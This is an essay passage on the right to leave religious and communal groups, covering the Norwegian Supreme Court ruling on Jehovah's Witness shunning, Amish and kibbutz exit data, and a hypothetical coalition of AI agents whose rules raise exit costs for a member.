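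### Jehovah's Witnesses in Norway

Norway gives religious communities public money, so its government could respond to shunning by withholding that money, without punishing anyone. A registered community may conduct legally valid weddings and claim a yearly grant for each member, about equal to what the state and municipalities spend per member on the Church of Norway. Under the Religious Communities Act of 2020, members may always resign in writing. The state may refuse a community money and registration if it seriously violates other people's rights or encourages such violations.

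In 2021, Jehovah's Witnesses in Norway claimed the state grant for 12,727 members. A former member then wrote to the government about how they treat people who leave. The county governor for Oslo refused the grant in January 2022 and withdrew the Witnesses' registration that December. The governor argued that shunning kept members from leaving freely and violated the rights of baptised children. Of the 724 communities that registered under the new law in 2021, only the Witnesses have lost their registration.

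In March 2024, the Oslo District Court ruled for the state because it thought that shunning violated children's rights, without deciding whether adults were free to leave. A year later, the Borgarting Court of Appeal (2025) reversed the ruling, though it had doubts about the children. On 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court of Norway (2026) dismissed the state's appeal. All five judges thought the state had failed to prove its case about children's rights, but they split three to two on whether shunning violates the right to leave.

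#### What happens to a Witness who leaves

The judges had to work out how the Witnesses' rules operate. Members may not keep company with anyone who has resigned or been expelled, including close relatives who live elsewhere. They may contact these relatives only about necessary family matters, interpreted narrowly. The rule does not apply within a household, so a marriage continues, and a boy of sixteen who resigns still eats with his parents. But he no longer shares their religious life, which takes up much of the family's free time.

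The elders enforce the rule more strictly against a leaver's friends than against relatives. A member who keeps seeing an unrelated leaver after repeated warnings may face a judicial committee and then expulsion. A member who keeps seeing a relative normally loses only certain privileges in the congregation, unless the two share religious activities or the member openly criticises the decision to expel the relative.

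#### The majority

The Norwegian judges disagreed on the outcome but agreed that the European Convention on Human Rights must protect members from improper pressure to stay in a religion. They reasoned from the convention's protection of the freedom to change one's religion, which the European Court of Human Rights had already held to cover improper pressure to convert. The European Court had found such pressure when Greek officers misused their rank to preach to their subordinates, but not when a Jehovah's Witness merely knocked on doors. It had never decided whether shunning counts as improper pressure.

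Justice Steen, for the majority, admitted that shunning can put clear psychological pressure on members not to resign. But she thought the pressure had to be quite severe before it became improper, especially when it came from people doing something they were free to do, such as avoiding another adult. If the state withdrew money and registration because members would not see their former friends, it would indirectly press them to do so. She compared a European case in which parents complained that their adult children had joined a monastic order that forbade contact with them. The European Court had rejected the complaint because it considered contact between adult relatives a private matter.

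The majority gave particular weight to the fact that shunning follows from the Witnesses' own doctrine, which members know when they join. Nobody threatens or coerces a member who is thinking of resigning. Steen also pointed out that the Witnesses run no schools, their children attend ordinary ones, and adults work with people of other beliefs. About 12,000 Witnesses are spread across the country, so someone who leaves does not face a neighbourhood made up entirely of Witnesses.

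In Barry's terms, the majority treated shunning as an associative cost. But it did not adopt the purely formal reading, under which the right to resign in writing would have been enough. Steen accepted that indirect pressure could in an extreme case violate the right to leave, and she considered what life would be like for someone who left. The commune, which has its own school and employs all its members, therefore could not rely on much of her reasoning.

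#### The dissent

Justice Poulsen, in dissent, thought that the majority had asked the wrong question. He asked how far the community may pressure its members not to talk to people who have left, since nobody was proposing to make them talk. If a mother avoids her son only out of her own conviction, the community has put no improper pressure on him. But the Witnesses have a rule against such contact, and she can face consequences for breaking it. Poulsen also quoted their books, which say that losing the company of family and friends may bring a person to his senses, and concluded that the Witnesses intended leavers to feel the loss.

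This comes close to calling the loss of the twelve friends in the earlier example an external cost. Poulsen also agreed with Barry about intrinsic costs, saying that a purely religious consequence, such as a teaching about life after death, should not count as improper pressure.

Poulsen gave little weight to members' knowing the shunning rule when they join. Many people give up rights and freedoms inside a religious community, and he thought this made it more important that they could regain them by leaving. He was most confident that shunning violates the right to leave in the case of children. Jehovah's Witnesses usually baptise young people between fifteen and eighteen, and Poulsen thought that a child who expects to lose most contact with her parents after moving out is under improper pressure to stay. He had considerable doubt about adults, but decided that shunning violated their right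 to leave too.

Poulsen also thought the state's response was proportionate. The Witnesses could still meet, preach, own property and hold religious weddings, although the weddings would have no legal effect.

#### Who had the better argument?

Poulsen was right to distinguish a member's decision to avoid somebody from an order to do so. A state can withhold a grant because of the order without objecting to the decision. The majority answered that the Witnesses accept that members may follow their consciences. But a mother who follows her conscience and often has lunch with her son may still lose her standing in the congregation.

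His argument about what members accept when they join is also stronger than the majority's. A girl whose parents and friends are all Witnesses may fully understand the rule at sixteen, but she can't know whether she will still believe at thirty. Bertram made the same point against Otsuka.

The majority had a better argument about evidence. Steen noted that the state had produced no systematic study showing that shunning keeps people from resigning. Most of the witnesses who described its effects had known about the rule and left anyway. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a person too frightened to leave is unlikely to testify against her congregation, and the Court of Appeal had found that some members do stay out of fear. But a government that withdraws registration from one community out of 724 should be able to show roughly how many people it is protecting. The state had evidence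 of only one expelled minor, a seventeen-year-old, and knew almost nothing about the case.

Poulsen replied that the state need only show a real and immediate risk, not that the rule had kept anyone from leaving. That standard is sensible for protecting children, because waiting for proof would mean waiting until the harm was done. It is less convincing for adults, because nearly every close-knit religious community creates some risk that people will stay to avoid losing their families.

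A government committee had noticed the same difficulty in 2013. It thought the state could justify refusing money to a community whose rules led to complete social exclusion or serious economic loss for people who left. But it advised against making this a condition in the law, because it would be very hard to tell which communities met it. One community might print its rule in a book while another enforced the same rule by gossip, and a state that acted only on written rules would punish the first community for being more honest.

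So the majority probably reached the right result for adults on the evidence it had, though partly for weak reasons. The dissent has a stronger case about children, and the majority did not rule out a different result if the state could show that congregations expel minors in significant numbers.

The court's majority found only that the state had not proved the violations it alleged, and expressly left open whether shunning might violate a child's rights in an individual case. The Jehovah's Witnesses (2026) therefore overstated the judgment when they announced that the court had found their practices "fully in compliance with Norwegian and international law".

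#### The grant

Kukathas would probably agree with neither side, because he thinks the state should not subsidise cultural groups. If Norway gave no community any money, the Witnesses would have little reason to complain about receiving none. But its constitution requires the state to support all religious and belief communities equally, so a refusal singles one community out. Okin, who opposed public funding for illiberal education, could more easily side with the dissent. Withholding a grant also interferes with a group much less than rewriting its rules would.

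For the member who leaves, however, the grant makes little difference. If the state had won, a woman whose mother refused to take her calls would still have been unable to talk to her. The Witnesses might have relaxed the rule to regain the grant, or they might have done without it. When the Norwegian government proposed the law, it warned that strict conditions could lead communities to give up the grant and look for money elsewhere, and that the state would then lose touch with them.

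### The Belgian prosecution

Belgium tried a much harsher remedy, criminal prosecution. After former members complained about shunning, prosecutors in Ghent charged the national association of Jehovah's Witnesses with inciting discrimination and hatred against people who had left. A criminal court convicted the association in 2021 and fined it €96,000. An appeal court acquitted it the next year, holding that freedom of religion covered teaching believers to avoid former members and that believers were free to choose their own company.

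The Belgian appeal court had a stronger case for restraint than the Norwegian majority. A criminal conviction condemns a community for what it teaches, and an elder who feared another fine might stop explaining a passage of scripture he sincerely believed. Losing a grant is much less serious. One can therefore think, as Poulsen did, that a state may stop funding a community that orders members to shun former members, and still think that Belgium should never have prosecuted.

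The Norwegian majority cited Belgium, Germany, Italy, the United States and Canada as countries whose higher courts had considered the practice and found no violation of anyone's rights. In the German case, which is the most instructive, the Berlin authorities had argued that fear of isolation kept Witnesses from resigning. A court there ruled for the Witnesses in 2005 because extensive inquiries across the country had not proved this. Poulsen answered that none of the foreign cases seemed to concern a measure as limited as refusing registration to protect the right to leave.

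The Belgian acquittal is compatible with both the formal and the substantive readings of the right of exit. A defender of the formal reading will say that nobody stopped the former members from leaving, so there was nothing to punish. A defender of the substantive reading, who would rather have spent the money on helping them start again, can also accept the acquittal, because a fine would not have given any of them somewhere to live or a new circle of friends.

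## What happens where people may leave

The Norwegian government lost its case partly because it had no systematic study of whether shunning keeps people from leaving. The share of members who stay is the easiest figure to collect, but it is not enough to tell, because members may stay either because they like their lives or because they would lose too much by leaving. The Amish of North America and the kibbutzim of Israel are useful cases because both let adults leave and researchers have counted those who did.

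### Amish teenagers and their choice

The Amish, whom political theorists often treat as the standard example of an illiberal group, do not count children as members of the church. *Consenting Adults?* (Mazie 2005) examines *rumspringa*, or "running around", the period in which young people decide whether to join. At sixteen, they no longer have to keep the church's rules, and for a year or more they can try cars, electricity, alcohol and rock music. They then accept baptism or leave, and between 80 and 90 per cent join.

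If staying in a group ever shows that people accept its rules, it should do so among the Amish. Locke said that nobody is born a member of a church, and the Amish come closer to practising this than most churches that baptise infants. A young Amish woman knows that other people live differently, has tried a little of that life herself, and must say aloud that she wants to join.

Rumspringa introduces Amish teenagers to the pleasures of the outside world more than to its work. A boy who has driven to a few parties has not learnt how to rent a flat or what a college would require of him. He left school after the eighth grade, as *Yoder* allows. He usually still lives with his parents and goes to the parties with other Amish teenagers. If the parties leave him ill and ashamed, he may conclude that life outside the community is like that.

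Leaving also has much more severe consequences once a person has joined. Greksa and Korbin (2002) explain in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* that someone who never joins gives up the way of life she grew up in and can expect less contact and help from her family. Someone who leaves after baptism faces excommunication and *Meidung*, the Amish form of shunning, which often cuts her off completely.

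Suppose a woman of nineteen thinks there is a three in four chance that she will be happy in the church. If she could leave at thirty as easily as at nineteen, she could join and find out. But if she joins now, she takes a one in four chance of having to choose between staying unhappily and losing her family. Some doubters will leave early to avoid this risk. But the church marries only baptised members, so a doubter who is in love with an Amish man has a strong reason to join before she is sure.

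Mazie concludes that exit cannot be the test of whether a group's rules are legitimate. He seems to be right, because if we cannot tell what staying means among the Amish, who ask every member to choose, we can hardly tell in a group that never asks. His conclusion mainly weakens the view that a high retention rate is evidence that members approve of how the group treats them. It is less of a problem for Kukathas, who thinks members are free whether 5 per cent of them leave or 50. Exit still has some value, since an Amish girl of seventeen is far better placed to leave than Yochonon Lowen was when he finished school in Quebec without having heard of science.

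### What the retention figures count

Newer figures are consistent with Mazie's range. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* gives an average retention rate of 85 per cent or more and estimates the Amish population at 421,200, about 10,000 more than a year earlier. The demographer Cory Anderson, who has studied records of over 263,000 Amish people, said in a Penn State interview that about 85 per cent remain and that even fewer seem to have left in recent years. By comparison, 56 per cent of Americans still identify with their childhood religion, according to a Pew Research Center finding reported by The Baptist Paper.

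That comparison is rough, since an American can call himself a Methodist without going to church for years, while an Amish member has to live as one every day. The Amish figure also mostly reflects a decision people make at about twenty. Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth* mentions that a few members leave after baptism and that the rate varies between communities. These members matter most to the question of exit costs, because they faced a heavier penalty than people who leave before baptism.

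Greksa and Korbin give a longer history for one Amish settlement, around Geauga County in northeast Ohio. They used its 1993 directory, in which parents report what has become of their adult children. The table shows the percentage of each group who were no longer Amish.

| Year of birth | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–37 | 32.6 | 30.3 |
| 1938–47 | 16.5 | 18.3 |
| 1948–57 | 13.1 | 9.0 |
| 1958–67 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

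The directory does not distinguish people who never joined from people who joined and left. Some people in the youngest group, aged 25 to 35, may have left later, although most leavers go before that age. The true figures may also be somewhat lower. For 29 per cent of the people Greksa and Korbin classed as no longer Amish, the parents had given no information and the directory had no entry, so some of them may have been living in another Amish settlement.

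The fall is still very large, and it happened while the Amish were seeing more of the outside world. Between 1973 and 1993, the share of male heads of household who farmed fell from 31 to 17 per cent, and more men worked in factories with non-Amish colleagues. Young women often worked outside the community before they married. If the Amish had stayed mainly because they did not know how other people lived, more of them should have left as they found out. So few Amish probably stay because, like Meliha, they have never heard of another way to live.

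The new jobs may have made it easier to stay. An Amish farmer needs 40 to 60 acres of decent land, while a factory worker needs only two to four acres for his horses. Factory work had once been grounds for excommunication, and Greksa and Korbin regard the church's later acceptance of it as an adaptation that let families remain in their home settlement. A man with no prospect of a farm could now earn a living without leaving the settlement or the church. If that is why fewer people left, the figures are evidence that life inside had improved, but they don't show whether an unhappy member could have left.

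#### Moving to another settlement

The Amish can also leave their neighbours without leaving their religion. In Geauga, 8.5 per cent of adult children had moved to another Amish settlement, slightly more than the 8.3 per cent who had stopped being Amish. Greksa and Korbin had no data on why these people moved. Elsewhere, the usual reasons are cheaper land and a congregation with a stricter or looser *Ordnung*, the rules a congregation lives by. A family that moves sees less of its relatives, but nobody shuns it, it can expect help in an emergency, and it can come back.

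Of the cases in the evidence, this is the closest to Kukathas's archipelago. It also resembles the gradational exit that Zucker wants, since a family can escape one set of rules and keep nearly everything else. A Hutterite or a member of the invented commune would be much better off with a dozen similar communities to choose from. But the choice does not help someone who objects to a rule that all the settlements share.

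Moves between settlements also complicate the retention rate. Of the Geauga families in which no child had left the church, 22 per cent had a child who had moved to another settlement, compared with 47 per cent of those in which at least one child had left. Greksa and Korbin suggest that both decisions may partly reflect dissatisfaction with the family, congregation or settlement. If so, the retention rate includes some people who stayed in the church but left the group that made them unhappy.

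### Do women leave less often than men?

Okin argued that women are often less able than men to leave. The Geauga figures seem to count against this claim, since 8.5 per cent of the men and 8.0 per cent of the women were no longer Amish, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Greksa and Korbin also cite the sociologist Thomas Meyers's study of the Elkhart-LaGrange settlement in Indiana, which found that men were about twice as likely as women to leave the church.

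Okin's claim is about how many of the women who want to leave are able to, so neither result confirms or refutes it. Suppose 10 men and 20 women want to leave a settlement of 100 men and 100 women. If all 10 men but only 10 of the women manage to, men and women will leave at the same rate, although the women are much less able to leave. Now suppose 10 men and 5 women want to leave and all of them do. Men will then leave at twice the rate of women, although everyone is equally able to leave.

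The Geauga result counts against a cruder version of Okin's view, on which a patriarchal religion will always keep more of its women than its men. The explanation may be that Amish boys and girls leave school at the same age and usually decide about baptism before they marry. Two of the three obstacles Okin described, worse schooling and early marriage, are therefore weaker for Amish girls than for many of the girls she had in mind, but only at the moment of choice. According to Anderson, Amish women marry at about 21 and married women have about seven children on average, so a wife who changes her mind at thirty is in a very different position from an unmarried woman of nineteen. A directory that recorded leavers' age and number of children as well as their sex would allow a much better test of Okin's claim.

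### Why strictness might keep people in

Among the Amish, the strictest groups seem to lose the fewest members. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports that fewer than 6 per cent of children leave more traditional Amish families, compared with about half in the most progressive ones.

The economist Laurence Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, models a religion as a club whose members benefit from each other's participation, for example when they sing hymns or build a barn together. Free-riders can harm the club by enjoying what others provide while contributing little. Rules that seem pointless, such as odd clothes or a ban on cinemas, can help the club by making life outside it less attractive to its members. This explanation does not assume that believers are irrational or have unusual tastes.

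Suppose a congregation has ten members, and each hour a member works for it produces benefits worth 10, shared equally, so that each member gets 1. An hour of fun in the town is worth 3 to the person who has it. Each member does better by going to town, but if all of them go, each gets 3, when each would have got 10 if they had all worked for the congregation.

Now suppose the congregation makes its members dress so strangely that an hour in town is worth only 0.5. Working for the congregation is then the better choice even for a selfish member, because it brings her 1. When everyone does it, each member gets 10. The rule makes every member better off by making time in town less valuable. It also discourages people who value their time outside the congregation more, since someone whose hours in town were worth 12 would not join on these terms.

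Critics of strict groups usually explain their customs by coercion, indoctrination or irrationality. To test Iannaccone's idea without these factors, economists writing on the Oxford University Press blog (2013) designed a laboratory experiment with no ideology, outcasts or close relationships. Subjects could contribute money to a group or keep it in a private investment, and could choose to join groups in which private investments paid less. This sacrifice made groups more cooperative. Free-riders tended to avoid these groups, and those who joined had more reason to contribute.

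The experiment shows that sacrifice can help a group whose members have not been brought up to believe in it. But the subjects were adults who had chosen their groups a few minutes earlier and could go home afterwards, and nobody would have shunned them for choosing another. The experiment therefore better explains why a convert might willingly accept strict rules than why someone born under them stays.

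It also matters whether a burden of membership lasts after a member leaves. A woman who wears odd clothes because her church requires it can take them off on the day she leaves. If the church also ended her schooling at fourteen, she will still lack an education ten years later. In Iannaccone's account, the first kind of burden can make membership better for everyone. The second kind may help the group in the same way, by giving its members fewer attractive things to do elsewhere, but it also makes life worse for those who leave. A group that wants committed members could therefore rely on rules about dress and leisure and still teach its girls enough to get a job.

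The low rate of leaving in traditional families fits Iannaccone's account, because their members may get more from each other. On the sociologist Donald Kraybill's account, in the same report, these families keep their children partly because leaving is harder. Conservative Amish live in more secluded places, and their restrictions can make the outside world seem distant and intimidating, whereas the children of progressive families can easily join a similar church that allows cars. Both explanations may be true, and we cannot work out how much each contributes from the difference between 6 per cent and one half.

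### The kibbutzim

Israel's kibbutzim provide better evidence on exit costs because a sudden change in the value of staying affected some communities more than others. A kibbutz is a voluntary community that owns its property in common and traditionally gave every member an equal share of its income. Young socialist immigrants founded the first one in 1910, and by 1995 there were 268, with about 120,000 members. Members who left could take none of the common property with them. As the economist Ran Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine, "you can't take your house or your share of the kibbutz swimming pool."

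The kibbutzim had much the same rule about property as the Hutterites in *Hofer v. Hofer*, but kibbutz children could get fourteen years of education at the community's expense, and members took a full part in Israeli society. The kibbutzim therefore show how common property affects exit when members also have the schooling to live elsewhere.

#### How shared wealth holds people in

Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, treats the kibbutz as a kind of insurance. Young people join before they know how much they will be able to earn, and equal shares protect them if they turn out to earn little. Those who turn out to be highly productive have a reason to leave, since they could keep all their earnings in the city, but the prospect of losing their share of the common property holds them back.

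To illustrate his model, suppose half the members turn out to be skilled and can earn 100, while the other half can earn 40, so the average is 70. Each member has also put some wealth into the common pool.

| Common wealth per member | Equal share if everyone stays | What a skilled member gets outside | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 100 | Leaves |
| 30 | 100 | 100 | Has no reason to leave |
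| 40 | 110 | 100 | Stays |

If the poorest of these kibbutzim insists on equal shares, its skilled members leave. The others then have 60 each, made up of the 40 they earn, their own 10 and the 10 that a skilled member left behind. The kibbutz could instead keep its skilled members by paying them 100 each, but everyone else would still get 60. A rich kibbutz can keep both equality and its most productive members, but a poor one has to give up one of them.

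With the same numbers, if a court made the kibbutz pay each leaver her share of the wealth, a skilled member of the richest kibbutz would have 140 outside and 110 inside, so she would leave. More wealth would not keep her there, because each extra unit would add the same amount to both figures. But with a payment of 10, she would have 110 either way. A rich community could therefore afford a modest fund for leavers, like the one Spinner-Halev suggested for the Hutterites, without giving up equality.

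This makes it harder to call the loss of a share in common property simply unjust. In a kibbutz, the rule that leavers forfeit their share protected the members with the worst prospects, and a court that ordered full payment would have helped skilled members at the expense of those members. The defence is weaker for people born in the community, who never agreed to the bargain, though they did receive the schooling and the promise of support. It is weaker still for the commune in the invented example, where the member got eight years of school and nothing suggests that the elders hold the property to insure women like her.

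#### What the debt crisis did

Before the mid-1980s, the kibbutzim guaranteed each other's debts and had similar standards of living. In the previous decade, many had borrowed heavily to enlarge their members' apartments and build dining halls and swimming pools, and inflation had made the loans easy to repay. In 1985 the government brought in a programme to stop inflation, with high interest rates and loans linked to prices, and some kibbutzim were suddenly deep in debt. The damage to each kibbutz depended largely on when it had borrowed. New regulations then ended the mutual guarantee, so each community had to live on what it had left.

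Abramitzky used this partly accidental difference to study the effects of wealth. His data covered 184 kibbutzim, about 70 per cent of the total, and included credit ratings, fixed capital and how members voted. While all of the kibbutzim still shared income equally, fewer people left the richer ones. Each step up on a four-point credit rating went with an exit rate 0.57 percentage points lower, after he allowed for differences such as size and members' ages. Support for socialist parties, his measure of belief in the kibbutz ideal, made no clear difference to how many people left.

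The evidence about individuals comes from a sample of Israelis for whom the Central Bureau of Statistics linked answers to the 1983 and 1995 censuses. *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection* (Abramitzky 2004) uses this sample to compare people who left a kibbutz with people who stayed. More than a fifth of members left between the two censuses. At least a high school education raised the chance of leaving by almost 10 percentage points, and people in highly skilled jobs were over 8 points more likely to leave. Once in the city, the leavers earned more than similar people who had grown up there.

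Many kibbutzim later gave up equal shares and began to pay members partly by what they earned. Richer kibbutzim were more likely to keep full equality. Abramitzky estimates that a kibbutz of average wealth had about a 14 per cent chance of doing so, and one a standard deviation richer had a 26 per cent chance. Ideology also mattered, but it explained less of the difference between kibbutzim than wealth did.

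The reforms illustrate Reitman and Gehlbach's point about exit as a form of pressure. The members who could most easily leave got better terms, while those with less to offer an employer lost some of their insurance. Older members were in a particularly weak position because they could hardly start again in the city and relied on younger people's work. Abramitzky found that kibbutzim with an older membership kept less equality, and he suggests that this was because they needed the young to stay.

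#### Were the members trapped?

Some people had evidently stayed for shared property such as the swimming pool, since fewer stayed where there was less of it. But the skilled members among them were in Joel's position rather than Ruth's, because they had good jobs to go to and would give up a share in valuable property if they left. On Olsaretti's account, they had stayed voluntarily, because they had an acceptable alternative.

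The less skilled members' decisions to stay are harder to interpret. They were less likely to leave, perhaps because they would have been poor in the city, but also because the kibbutz paid them more than their work would have earned elsewhere. Okin feared groups that give the worst treatment to the people least able to leave. In terms of income, the kibbutz did the opposite. A low rate of leaving can therefore come from generosity in one group and oppression in another.

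The study has limits. The crisis was not pure luck, since some financial officers made worse decisions than others, and losing its best workers may lower a kibbutz's credit rating. The census data did not include each person's kibbutz, so Abramitzky could not check whether richer kibbutzim kept more of their skilled members. A review of his later book, *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, also advises caution in generalising from the period 1983 to 1995. Because he studied income, education and jobs, his results do not show how leavers got on with their parents or whether they were happier.

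### Asking the people who left

To learn about family contact and mental health, researchers usually have to ask former members, as they have with former Jehovah's Witnesses and former strictly Orthodox Jews. Interviews can show things that no census records, such as what leaving is like for someone whose mother will not answer the telephone. But they cannot show how hard leaving is for members in general, because they exclude people who stayed because leaving was too hard.

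Suppose 100 members of a sect want to leave. Forty have savings or a relative outside, and they go. The other sixty stay because they have neither. A researcher finds all forty leavers and learns that thirty have jobs. She might report that three-quarters of leavers find work, but she can't infer that the sixty would have the same chance, since they lack the savings or relatives that helped the forty.

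The sample can also make leaving look worse than it is. A researcher who finds her subjects through a support group will meet lonely and angry leavers more often than those who rarely think about the group they left. Even a representative sample of leavers would not show that leaving had caused their troubles. A woman who is depressed after she leaves may have been depressed for years before, and may have left because of it.

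Abramitzky's census data avoided much of this difficulty because they described people before they left and included those who stayed. A study of a strict religious group would need to do the same. Researchers could interview a large sample of members in private at eighteen, and again every few years wherever they lived. Besides income and health, they should ask whether members had ever wanted to leave, what had stopped them, and how often they saw their parents. Few elders would welcome such a study, and members who feared the elders might not answer honestly.

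### How to tell contentment from entrapment

The best evidence would come from a change in the help available to members who want to leave, made for reasons unrelated to how happy they are. A state that planned to give leavers six months' rent and a place on a training course could start in half its districts, chosen at random. If many more people then left in those districts, some members had been staying because they could not afford to go. In other districts, the state could send every adult a letter explaining that they may leave and where to get help. If the letter alone led people to leave, they had lacked information more than money.

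A result in which nobody left would be harder to interpret. The members might be content, as Kukathas supposes Fatima to be. But easier exit can also make leaders treat people better, so the elders might have let the women into the assembly because the women were now able to leave. The researchers would have to record how the group treated its members before and after the change, including how long girls stayed at school and who controlled the money. If that treatment had not changed and nobody left, contentment would be the much more likely explanation.

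Even this would not deal with the effects of upbringing. A woman who learnt as a child that a good daughter never leaves may ignore both the letter and the money, and Okin and Kukathas would disagree about what her refusal meant. If a state raised the school-leaving age from fourteen to sixteen, researchers could gather some evidence by comparing the girls who just missed the change with those a year younger. If many more of the younger girls later left the group, schooling had affected whether they stayed. The comparison would not show whether the extra two years had enabled them to do what they already wanted or, as the elders would certainly say, had changed what they wanted.

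## Leaving a coalition of AI agents

Churches, communes and kibbutzim hold their members through faith, family and common property. People may come to depend just as heavily on groups they join for purely practical reasons. One such group would be a coalition of AI agents that finds its members work, insures them and introduces them to each other. Researchers writing in 2025 and 2026 treat such coalitions mostly as a possibility, so we can apply the debate to them only by analogy and with an invented case.

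### Agents, principals and coalitions

An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *Designing Loyalty*, by Genasci Smith, Wu and King, contrasts agents with chatbots, which return text and wait for the next prompt. The user gives an agent a goal, and the agent chooses what to do and may call on other programs or agents for help.

The *principal* is the person on whose behalf an agent acts. The word comes from economics and law, where the agent is usually another person, such as an estate agent who sells a house for its owner. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents that search, negotiate and buy things for human principals. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the economic theory of the relationship between principal and agent to AI. The theory is largely about trust, because an agent often knows more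 about its work than its principal does, so she cannot easily check whether it serves her interests.

A *coalition* of AI agents is a group of agents that have different principals, pool resources, information or bargaining power, and act together. For example, ten neighbours' agents form a coalition if they compare the prices a roofer has quoted them and offer him all ten roofs at one rate, but not if each only asks him for a price.

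### What exists now

*Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes personal agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that already let users connect their email, calendars, financial accounts and purchase histories, and hand over decisions such as booking travel or choosing insurance. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports that there are also common standards for agents to communicate with each other and with outside tools, and cites early studies in which people with more capable AI assistants got better deals.

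AI agents can also bargain. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with an AI system as adviser, coach or delegate. The groups gained most when delegates were available, although people preferred advisers. The players were bargaining with each other, so the experiment did not test a coalition, but it suggests that people may have to give up some control to get the best terms.

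Coalitions that bargain for thousands of people are still hypothetical. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines homeowners who pool their agents in a "bargaining club" when a developer wants to build nearby. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and the software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. He also imagines the agents of 10,000 residents instantly forming a "digital union" to demand payment from a polluting factory.

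People would have a good reason to form such coalitions. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, an online essay, argues that companies can design their AI systems to work together, while agents that serve individuals with different goals may struggle to coordinate. The essay's solution is a state that aims to empower its citizens. But if the essay is right about the problem, people who don't expect such a state have a reason to pool their agents.

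A coalition that helps its members can still harm other people. If it raises the fees its members charge, for example, their customers pay more. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict among the ways systems of many agents can fail.

### Ines and her coalition

Ines is a hypothetical 41-year-old garden designer. Six years ago she joined a coalition that now has 40,000 members. Its agents find her work, negotiate her fees, arrange her insurance and warn her own agent about fraud. She meets most of her friends and clients at its events. She earned $48,000 in the year before she joined and now earns $60,000 a year, $45,000 of it through the coalition. She and her daughter need about $30,000 a year to live on.

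Ines may withdraw at a month's notice, but the coalition's rules bar members and their agents from doing business with a former member for two years. The table sorts her losses into Barry's three classes of exit cost: losses of something only the group can give, losses that result from other people's choices about whom to associate with, and losses from penalties that the group has no right to impose.

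| What Ines would lose | Amount | Barry's class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher fees from joint bargaining | $9,000 a year | Intrinsic | They depend on many members acting together |
| Work from members who prefer to hire members | $12,000 a year | Associative | Clients may choose whom they hire |
| Work from members who would still hire her | $24,000 a year | External | The two-year ban stops them |
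| The group rate for insurance and fraud protection | $2,000 a year | Intrinsic | It depends on a large pool of members |
| A lower premium for her good claims record | $1,500 a year | External | The coalition keeps the record |
| Her credits and her share of the reserve fund | $9,000, once | Probably external | Her money and her concessions helped to build them up |
| The company of her friends | No price | Associative | They may choose whom they see |

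If Ines left under the present rules, she would have an income of $15,000 and pay $3,500 more for insurance, leaving her $11,500. If the state removed every external cost, she would have $37,000 a year and $9,000 in savings. Barry's remedies would take her from far below what she needs to somewhat above it. They would help her much more than they would help Ruth, the widow who cannot read, because Ines has skills that people outside will pay for.

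Ines can also replace her intrinsic losses more easily than a believer can. A Catholic can receive communion only from the Catholic Church, but any coalition of similar size could offer Ines a group insurance rate. How much she loses in the end depends partly on whether another coalition exists and will take her.

Part of the $9,000 is credit for things Ines has gone without, because her agent has often given way to others. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two agents trying to book the same holiday accommodation for different users. One gives way, and the other pays it in a virtual currency, which the first agent can spend on something its user cares about more. Some proposals for local currencies would bar people from exchanging the currency for ordinary money, to keep the benefits in the community. If the agents' currency had the same rule, a leaver's credits would be worthless.

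The rest of the $9,000 is her share of a reserve fund for members who fall ill. The coalition has a better case for keeping this part. As with common property on a kibbutz, the prospect of losing their share gives healthy members a reason to stay, which protects members who are likely to need the fund.

#### When an agent does the shunning

Ines's friends are free to stop seeing her. But suppose her friend Tom lets his agent sort his messages, and by default the coalition's software hides messages sent by former members. Ines invites Tom to dinner and hears nothing. Tom doesn't know that she wrote, so he hasn't decided to avoid her.

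Barry's scheme can probably classify this new case. The loss is external rather than associative, because the coalition imposed it and Tom has not chosen to avoid Ines. The loss would become associative if Tom learnt about the setting and decided to keep it.

Expulsion could also begin with an automated decision. Tomašev and colleagues propose that automated overseers watch agents for fraud and that automated adjudicators freeze suspicious accounts. Human experts would review only the most complex, novel or serious cases. Acting quickly makes sense when software can spend money in seconds, but a freeze could stop three-quarters of Ines's income before she heard the accusation. Barry's demand for a fair hearing would then require a person to hear her case soon after the freeze.

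### What Kukathas, Galston, Okin and Shachar would require

None of these four theorists wrote about AI agents in the works this debate draws on, so the verdicts on Ines attributed to them are inferences from what they wrote about other groups.

Kukathas would find Ines free to leave, since nobody is holding her and a month is a reasonable time to settle accounts. He would probably also allow the two-year ban, because he lets associations set and enforce their own rules, and a member who wants Ines to design his garden can leave too.

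She is like the worker in Kukathas's example whose employer gives her a raise, because she has more to lose by leaving now that the coalition has increased her income. But the coalition has also worsened her alternative. If she could return to the $48,000 she used to earn, she would lose only the raise by leaving. Even without the ban, she would earn $39,000, because many of her old clients have joined the coalition and now prefer to hire members.

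Even Kukathas's formal right of exit would require the coalition to stop its agents from acting in a member's name after she leaves. *Delegation Rights* (2026) defends both a user's right to let an agent act for her on accounts she already holds and her right to withdraw that permission. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), an agent that exceeds the powers its user delegated violates the relationship between them. If the coalition's agents kept bidding for work in Ines's name after her notice expired, they would, to a small extent, be keeping her in the group.

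Withdrawing an agent's authority is not the same as leaving a coalition, though. Ines could switch off her agent tonight and still owe $4,000 for paving stones it ordered last week. Kukathas would presumably say she must pay, since a right to leave does not cancel debts.

Galston would ask whether Ines knows her alternatives, can assess them, is free from psychological coercion and is fit to live another way. She worked for herself for ten years before she joined, so she probably meets all four conditions. But he also wants people to be able to afford to leave, and $11,500 is well under half of what she and her daughter need. He would probably view the two-year ban much like communal property that reverts to the group, as an arrangement that nullifies the right of exit and that the state has a duty to prevent. The loss of $9,000 would probably not trouble him by itself.

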